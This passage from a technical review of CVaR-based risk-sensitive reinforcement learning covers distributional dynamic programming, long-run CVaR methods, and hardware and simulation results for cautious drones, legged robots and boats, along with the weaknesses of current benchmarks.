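In the grid, the agent started from functions fitted to a risk-neutral policy. Random thresholds then made learning faster and more consistent. Without this initialisation, the agent failed to find a good route even with random thresholds, so the new exploration strategy does not eliminate blindness to success.

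The method learns separate functions for each time step, which requires a fixed horizon, and the experiments stored them in tables. Muni and colleagues consider the fixed horizon and the extra work of learning two functions its main limits. Their own Q-learning method needs only one function and handles discounted infinite-horizon tasks, but neither paper compares the two methods.

### A distribution for every state and threshold

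Lim and Malik's difficulty disappears if the agent stores a separate distribution for each threshold. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory of this approach. The method tracks the agent's "stock", which is the negative of the remaining threshold b. In each sweep, for every state and stock, the algorithm picks the action that gives the best score for the whole distribution of stock plus future return, and stores that action's distribution.

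They ask which scores this procedure can maximise. With a fixed horizon, a score must satisfy two conditions:

- **Mixtures.** If one policy scores at least as high as another from every starting point, it must also score at least as high when chance picks the starting point.
- **Discounting.** Multiplying all returns by γ must not reverse a preference.

CVaR fails the first condition, as the coin example showed. The expected shortfall below a fixed threshold meets both conditions, so the algorithm maximises CVaR in the usual two stages, with an inner step that minimises this shortfall and an outer search over thresholds.

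Tasks with an infinite horizon and discounting need more than these two conditions. A sufficient extra condition is that the score is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most a constant multiple of the change in the distribution.

| Objective | Fixed horizon | Infinite horizon with discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | Yes | Yes |
| Expected shortfall below a target, and so CVaR | Yes | Yes |
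| Expected distance from a target | Yes | Yes |
| Expected squared distance from a target | Yes | No guarantee |
| Probability of exceeding a target | Yes | Can fail |
| Probability of exceeding a target by a fixed margin | Only without discounting | No guarantee |

The failure in the fifth row occurs because the agent can postpone its reward forever. Suppose an agent maximises the probability of a positive return, and at each step it can either earn 1 and stop, or earn nothing and wait. Waiting one more step never lowers this probability as long as the agent eventually stops, so the algorithm may choose to wait at every step, and the agent never earns anything. The expected shortfall does not have this problem, because each delay reduces the discounted return.

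In undiscounted tasks of fixed length, distributional dynamic programming without the stock can maximise only linear and exponential functions of the return, which ordinary dynamic programming can also maximise.

For CVaR, the algorithm can start from any return distributions with bounded means, whereas Bäuerle and Ott's value iteration needs a starting function from a restricted class. Ávila Pires and colleagues also bound the loss of CVaR by 4ε if the inner problem is solved to within ε and the thresholds are ε apart. This bound looks too optimistic at small α, because a policy that loses an extra ε/α in a fraction α of episodes raises the expected shortfall by only ε but can lower the CVaR by ε/α. At α = 0.05 that is 20ε, so the inner problem needs a more precise solution when α is small.

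They built a neural-network agent on these principles and trained it on the Atari game Pong. By changing only the initial stock, they made the same trained agent aim for different final scores. The guarantees do not extend to the network. Moghimi and Ku use a related method for spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of CVaRs at several levels. These measures include the mixture of CVaR and the mean.

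### Tasks that never end

A power grid or a factory has no episodes, and its operator may care less about a discounted total than about how bad the worst hours are. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, therefore maximise the CVaR of the reward in a single period, once the system has settled into its long-run behaviour. (They work with costs.)

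This objective ignores the order in which bad periods arrive. One machine might lose 10 on a random 5% of days, and another might lose 10 every day for one year in twenty. Both have a long-run CVaR of −10 at α = 0.05. Measured by yearly totals, the second machine is far riskier because it loses 3,650 in its bad year, while the first loses about 180 in a typical year.

Ignoring the order also makes the problem simpler. The threshold q is now the α-quantile of the one-period reward, a single number that stays the same from period to period, so the agent does not have to remember past rewards. The difficulty is that q depends on the policy, and the best policy depends on q. The algorithm learns both from one continuous run, with three updates after each period:

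1. The threshold q moves towards the α-quantile, in the same way as the learned threshold in CVaR policy gradients.
2. Q-learning updates the value of the action just taken, with q − (q − r)⁺/α in place of the reward r. It also subtracts the value of a fixed reference state, which stops the estimates from growing without limit.
3. The policy moves a small step towards the action with the highest value in each state, while keeping a small, shrinking probability for every other action.

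The policy must again change more slowly than the threshold. Using noisy updates to gradually solve several linked equations is called stochastic approximation. The replaced reward in the second update is noisy when α is small. For example, with q = 0 and α = 0.05, a reward of −10 becomes −200, and any positive reward becomes 0.

Wang and colleagues prove that the threshold and the values follow their correct targets as the policy changes. Their guarantee for the policy is only local. If the policy comes close enough to a suitable deterministic policy late enough in training, it converges to that policy, which is at least as good as its neighbours but not necessarily the best. A policy such as "always safe" in the coin example can be optimal for its own threshold while a different threshold leads to a better policy.

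An earlier algorithm by Rojas and Lee (2025) has been proven to converge to the optimal CVaR, but the proof requires the agent to keep updating all actions in balanced proportions. Wang and colleagues drop that requirement so that the agent can explore less over time. In their experiments on machine replacement and energy storage, their method came closer to the optimal CVaR on average, and its preferred actions changed less often during training.

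## What do tests on navigation and control show?

Most robots that use CVaR take the action with the highest CVaR in each state. This per-step rule does not necessarily maximise static or nested CVaR, so a robot's success with it is evidence that some form of caution helped, but little evidence about static CVaR. In published tests, mild caution often reduces collisions and falls, but strong caution can make a robot too slow or even less safe. The best risk level differs between environments.

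### A walking robot with a minimum CVaR

In the 2025 study *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit trained a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, to follow speed commands. The training maximises the mean return subject to a minimum static CVaR.

The method only approximates this objective. To save time, Zeng and Dixit cut each simulated run short and add the critic's estimate of the remaining mean return, so the method accounts for bad luck after the cut only on average. They also set the required minimum to a moving average of the VaR of recent returns. Because CVaR is never above VaR, the robot rarely meets this requirement, and the constraint keeps pushing the worst returns upwards. The designer therefore controls the robot's caution through α rather than through a fixed safety requirement.

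Zeng and Dixit trained policies on flat simulated ground, with noisy sensors and slightly varying joint gains (how strongly the motors correct position errors), then tested ten policies per risk level in eight altered simulators. With drifting velocity readings or delayed commands, the policies trained at α = 0.05 had nearly twice the mean return and CVaR of ordinary PPO. Policies trained at smaller risk levels also did better on rough ground and when pushed. But α = 0.25 was best with altered friction and with outdated sensor readings, and PPO was best on a 20-degree slope and with joint gains between 10 and 50. Training had varied the gains only between 22 and 27, so the cautious policies had no advantage when a disturbance from training became stronger.

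On the real robot, they compared three policies on flat ground, a ramp, and turf that hid soft cones 11 cm high.

| Surface | α = 0.05 | α = 0.25 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: success, reward per second | 100%, 1.05 | 100%, 1.31 | 100%, 1.35 |
| Ramp: success, reward per second | 55%, 0.95 | 70%, 1.32 | 30%, 1.18 |
| Turf: success, reward per second | 85%, 1.01 | 60%, 1.14 | 55%, 1.09 |

On flat ground, caution reduced the reward by 22% at α = 0.05 and by 3% at α = 0.25. The most cautious policy took short steps, which kept it upright on the turf but prevented it from climbing the ramp in 30% of attempts. The PPO policy walked fast and lost its balance when a foot hit something unexpected.

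The paper reports 15 trials per policy and surface, but the success rates are all multiples of 5%, which fits 20 trials better. Assuming 20 trials, the gap from PPO is nearly three standard errors for α = 0.25 on the ramp and about two for α = 0.05 on the turf.

Since no risk level was best everywhere, Zeng and Dixit had the robot choose among the three policies using a multi-armed bandit, which tries every option and increasingly picks the one with the highest observed reward. On flat ground and the ramp, it settled on the policy with the highest reward within about two minutes. On the turf, it dropped the α = 0.05 policy, which had the highest success rate, because it received the least reward. Selecting policies by average reward alone can undo the caution learned in training, which Zeng and Dixit list as one of the method's limitations.

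### Choosing the risk level at every step

The per-step rule lets an operator change α after training, but the learned values may not suit the new α. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, tested this on a simulated boat that must reach a goal past obstacles and invisible whirlpools, a task from *Robust Unmanned Surface Vehicle Navigation with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

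The standard agent in this comparison is an implicit quantile network that chooses the actions with the highest mean return during training and applies CVaR only at deployment. Two further rules adjust α during the trip. One lowers it near obstacles, and the other, from Liu, van Kampen and de Croon's *Adaptive Risk-Tendency* (2022), lowers it when the worse half of the predicted returns becomes more spread out.

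Zhang and colleagues' own agent, PAIQN, puts random weights on the quantiles when it chooses actions early in training. This makes its early choices more varied, but the weights approach equality as training goes on, so the agent ends up learning the ordinary mean-maximising policy. At deployment, it gives each action the lowest score that near-equal weights can produce. The table shows the percentage of the 150 trips in each setting that reached the goal.

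| Rule at deployment | Standard, easy | Standard, hard | PAIQN, easy | PAIQN, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 30.7 | 17.3 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 54.7 | 43.3 | 94.7 | 82.7 |
| CVaR, α = 0.75 | 92.0 | 67.3 | 96.7 | 81.3 |
| Mean, α = 1 | 92.7 | 73.3 | 96.0 | 82.7 |
| α set by distance to obstacles | 92.7 | 74.0 | 96.7 | 80.0 |
| α set by spread of bad returns | 89.3 | 65.3 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
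| Lowest score near equal weights | Not tested | Not tested | 97.3 | 86.7 |

At α = 0.25, both agents usually failed. In the easy setting, only about 1% of the standard agent's trips ran out of time, so nearly all its failures were collisions, which in this study include leaving the area. Its successful trips averaged 83 seconds, compared with 35 seconds under the mean rule.

Zhang and colleagues blame the quantiles that CVaR discards. A mismatch between the learned returns and the boat's behaviour probably also contributes. The standard agent's return distributions describe the returns the boat would get if it maximised the mean after the current step, but the boat applies CVaR again at the next step. As a result, a detour that looks safe if taken once can be a bad choice when the boat keeps making detours.

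The most successful rule is almost risk-neutral. If the weights can differ from equal weights by at most a small Kullback–Leibler divergence ρ, the lowest possible score is about √(2ρ) standard deviations below the mean. Zhang and colleagues used ρ = 0.005 on the water, which puts the score about 0.1 standard deviations below the mean. For normally distributed returns, CVaR is about as far below the mean at α = 0.95, and 1.27 standard deviations below it at α = 0.25.

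Better training also helped more than any choice of risk level. In the hard setting, it raised the mean rule's success rate from 73% to 83%, and the cautious weights then added 4 points. The same happened in an indoor drone task adapted from Liu and colleagues' work. The standard agent's best fixed risk level was 0.5, at which it succeeded in 70% of flights and collided in 6%. Liu and colleagues' adaptive rule did about equally well. PAIQN with the plain mean succeeded in 84% of flights and collided in 7.5%. Its cautious weights made almost no difference in this task, which is unsurprising because a ρ of 0.0001 subtracts only about 0.014 standard deviations.

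### Earlier drones, arms and legs

*EPOpt* (2016), the oldest of these studies, trained simulated robots on the worst of a set of sampled physical parameters. It aims to optimize the CVaR across versions of the simulator, so its tail consists of the unfavourable versions, much like the hard tasks in RoML.

Later work made the risk level adjustable. In *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019), the policy and critic take α as an input, and a formula gives the CVaR directly from the critic's predictions. *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Choi, Dance and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to a mobile robot, using a learned return distribution. Both methods apply the risk measure to the future return from the current state, so they follow the per-step rule.

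Bodnar, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping*, did the same for camera-guided robot arms that pick up objects, in simulation and on hardware. They report a higher grasping success rate and faster learning, but attribute both to learning a return distribution. That also helps a risk-neutral robot, so the gains are not evidence for CVaR.

Liu and colleagues' drone study shows the trade-off between speed and safety most clearly. The drone, a 27.5-gram Crazyflie quadcopter, has four laser rangefinders and detects an obstacle only if one of the beams hits it. During training, each episode used a random risk level α, and one network learned from all the episodes without α as an input. The table shows the results for 100 simulated layouts with 12 obstacles.

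| Risk level | Success | Collision | Neither | Flight time | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 59% | 17% | 24% | 18.5 s | 20.4 |
| α = 0.25 | 67% | 25% | 8% | 13.2 s | 21.6 |
| α = 0.5 | 66% | 28% | 6% | 9.5 s | 19.8 |
| α = 0.75 | 62% | 31% | 7% | 8.6 s | 18.3 |
| α = 1 | 57% | 41% | 2% | 8.1 s | 16.3 |
| Adaptive | 70% | 15% | 15% | 11.8 s | 24.9 |

Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 cut collisions by more than half, but the drone often ran out of time, so its success rate hardly changed. The adaptive rule, which kept α between 0.1 and 1, had the highest success rate. Its collision rate differed from that of α = 0.1 by two points, which is well within the sampling error for 100 layouts.

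Each of three agents then made 15 flights with the real drone. The risk-neutral agent collided five times, while the adaptive agent and the one with α = 0.1 never did. In the first of the three test rooms, successful flights took 10.1 seconds for the risk-neutral agent, 12.3 for the adaptive agent and 14.4 for the agent with α = 0.1.

*Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a survey, reports that the adaptive rule has higher success rates than fixed policies. This holds for the simulated layouts with 6 and 12 obstacles. With 2 obstacles, a fixed α = 0.25 succeeded slightly more often than the adaptive rule, and on the real drone a fixed α = 0.1 did equally well.

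*Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Frey and colleagues, 2023) presents a version of PPO for legged robots in which the critic learns a return distribution. It computes advantages from a risk-weighted average of that distribution in each state, which makes it another per-step method. The main version replaces CVaR with the Wang measure, which gives more weight to low returns but still gives some to high ones. At the most cautious setting used in training, the worst tenth of returns gets about 59% of the weight.

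Schneider and colleagues commanded ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to walk up two steps of different heights. The table gives the number of attempts that ended in refusal, failure or success.

| Setting | 27 cm step | 41 cm step |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 2 refused, 4 failed, 2 succeeded | 6 refused, 1 failed |
| Risk-neutral | 1 refused, 6 failed, 1 succeeded | 7 failed |
| Risk-seeking | 3 failed, 5 succeeded | 7 failed |

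These counts follow from the published percentages, which fit eight trials per setting at the lower step and seven at the higher one. The paper's text reverses these two numbers. No policy could climb the higher step, and caution prevented a futile attempt in six of seven trials. At the lower step, the risk-seeking policy had the most successes and the fewest failures.

In simulation, the CVaR variant earned the lowest return of those Schneider and colleagues compared. They suspect that ignoring part of the distribution makes training less stable, but they trained each variant only once. Their hardware results therefore support risk-sensitive walking, but not CVaR in particular. *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (2023) also uses a learned return distribution and switches policies based on the spread of its quantiles.

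### Limits on the tail of a safety cost

A designer can also leave safety costs out of the reward and limit them separately. Yang and co-authors did this in 2021 with Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), which maximises the mean return subject to a CVaR limit on a safety cost, such as contact with hazards. Because high costs are bad, CVaR here measures the upper tail of the cost distribution.

*GIN* (2022), a paper on automated driving, describes how the method works. A critic predicts the mean m and the standard deviation s of the future cost, and WCSAC treats this cost as normally distributed:

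CVaR = m + s φ(z)/α

where z is the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. The limit applies to the future cost from every state and action, so WCSAC uses a per-step constraint. For a fixed first action, the limit at the start is a static one. Requiring it everywhere is stricter, because a state that the agent almost never reaches can violate the limit without affecting the worst 5% of whole episodes.

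The CVaR formula for normally distributed costs is inaccurate when disasters are rare. If an episode costs 1,000 with probability 0.002 and nothing otherwise, the mean cost is 2 and the standard deviation is about 45. At α = 0.05, the formula gives a CVaR of 94, more than twice the correct value of 40. At α = 0.002, it gives 144, but the correct value is 1,000.

A later version of WCSAC learns the quantiles instead. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic* (2026) points out that WCSAC still uses the critic's own risk estimate to set the penalty for unsafe behaviour. If the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too low and the agent violates the limit. The paper's method bases the penalty on the costs that actually occur.

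*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) compared WCSAC with a rival method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards, and found similar performance. But the comparison used α = 0.9, an almost risk-neutral setting, because WCSAC had performed best there. At that level the formula adds only about 0.2 standard deviations to the mean, compared with 2.1 at α = 0.05, so the comparison provides very little evidence about control of the tail.

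Static CVaR can be optimized exactly in small control problems. Chapman and colleagues do this to find all the starting water levels from which a stormwater controller can keep the CVaR of the largest overflow below a chosen limit. An engineer can then see the starting levels from which no controller can meet that limit. Their example has two physical state variables, far fewer than a walking robot has.

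### When caution raises the average

In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the risk-neutral drone had the lowest mean return of all the quantile-network agents, 16.3 compared with 21.6 at α = 0.25. Schneider and colleagues also found that returns generally rose with risk aversion. In theory, risk aversion should have lowered the average return somewhat, because no policy has a higher mean than the one that maximises it.

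The risk-neutral agents in these tests must have failed to maximise the mean. Their value estimates may have been too optimistic, or their training may have covered too few of the situations they met later. Using the lower quantiles would then correct some of the optimism. This benefits a robot, but it is not the trade-off between average and tail that CVaR describes, and better value estimates might provide the same benefit. Zhang and colleagues' results with the mean rule support this. A fair test of CVaR must therefore compare it with a well-trained risk-neutral agent.

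Zeng and Dixit's method performed about as well as PPO under the training conditions. Its cautious policies outperformed PPO only when some of those conditions changed in the simulator.

### Benchmarks with a planted hazard

To test whether an algorithm finds the CVaR-optimal policy, researchers usually take a standard task and add a hazard in one place, such as the guard in the Guarded Maze or the noisy regions in LunarLander and InvertedPendulum. They then know the cautious choice in advance and can count how often the agent makes it. They can't use a drone's success rate in a cluttered room for this test, even if the rate is high, because nobody knows the CVaR-optimal policy there.

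In LunarLander, the landing side with the higher CVaR depends on the noise and bonus the designer sets. Normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 100 lowers the CVaR of landing on the right by about 140 points at α = 0.2, if nothing else varies. Mead and colleagues give that side a bonus of 70 points, which leaves the left ahead by about 70. A bonus of 150 would make the "reckless" right side the correct choice.

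The noise in these regions also affects every visit, so an agent can learn about it from a few episodes. The driving game is closer to the problem that makes CVaR hard to learn, because hard braking is rare.

Luo and Delage consider designing environments with a meaningful risk-averse objective to be a research problem in itself. A better benchmark would have dangers that arise from the task's dynamics and are rare enough to matter only in the tail. Avoiding them should lower average return somewhat. The designer would also need a reference policy, and could compute one for a small model with an exact method such as Bäuerle and Ott's.

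### Few runs and simulated disasters

The hardware tests have too few runs to measure the tail of the outcome distribution. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of 15 drone flights is one and a half flights. Liu and colleagues, Schneider and colleagues, and Zeng and Dixit therefore report how often the robot succeeds, along with measures such as speed or reward, and do not estimate CVaR on the real robot. Even zero collisions in 15 flights is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate of up to 18%.

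CVaR methods can succeed with one random seed and fail with the next, as CVaR-PPO did in Mead and colleagues' mazes, so repeating the test does not replace repeating the training. Zeng and Dixit's simulations used ten training runs per risk level, but Schneider and colleagues compared their risk-sensitive variants with one run each. Zhang and colleagues tested on three separate sets of layouts, which measures how much results vary between layouts but not between training runs.

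The tail comes from simulated episodes. To prepare a robot for the real world, researchers vary the simulator's physical parameters, sensor noise or obstacle layouts between episodes, a practice called domain randomisation. The ranges they choose determine which bad episodes the robot encounters, and so what CVaR measures. CVaR's guarantee against model errors therefore does not cover a hidden cone if the robot trained only on flat ground. Zeng and Dixit's most cautious policy still handled the cones well, but the guarantee does not explain this result.

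Liu and colleagues also built a U-shaped obstacle, which the drone had probably rarely encountered in training. All the agents got stuck in its corner, whatever their risk level.
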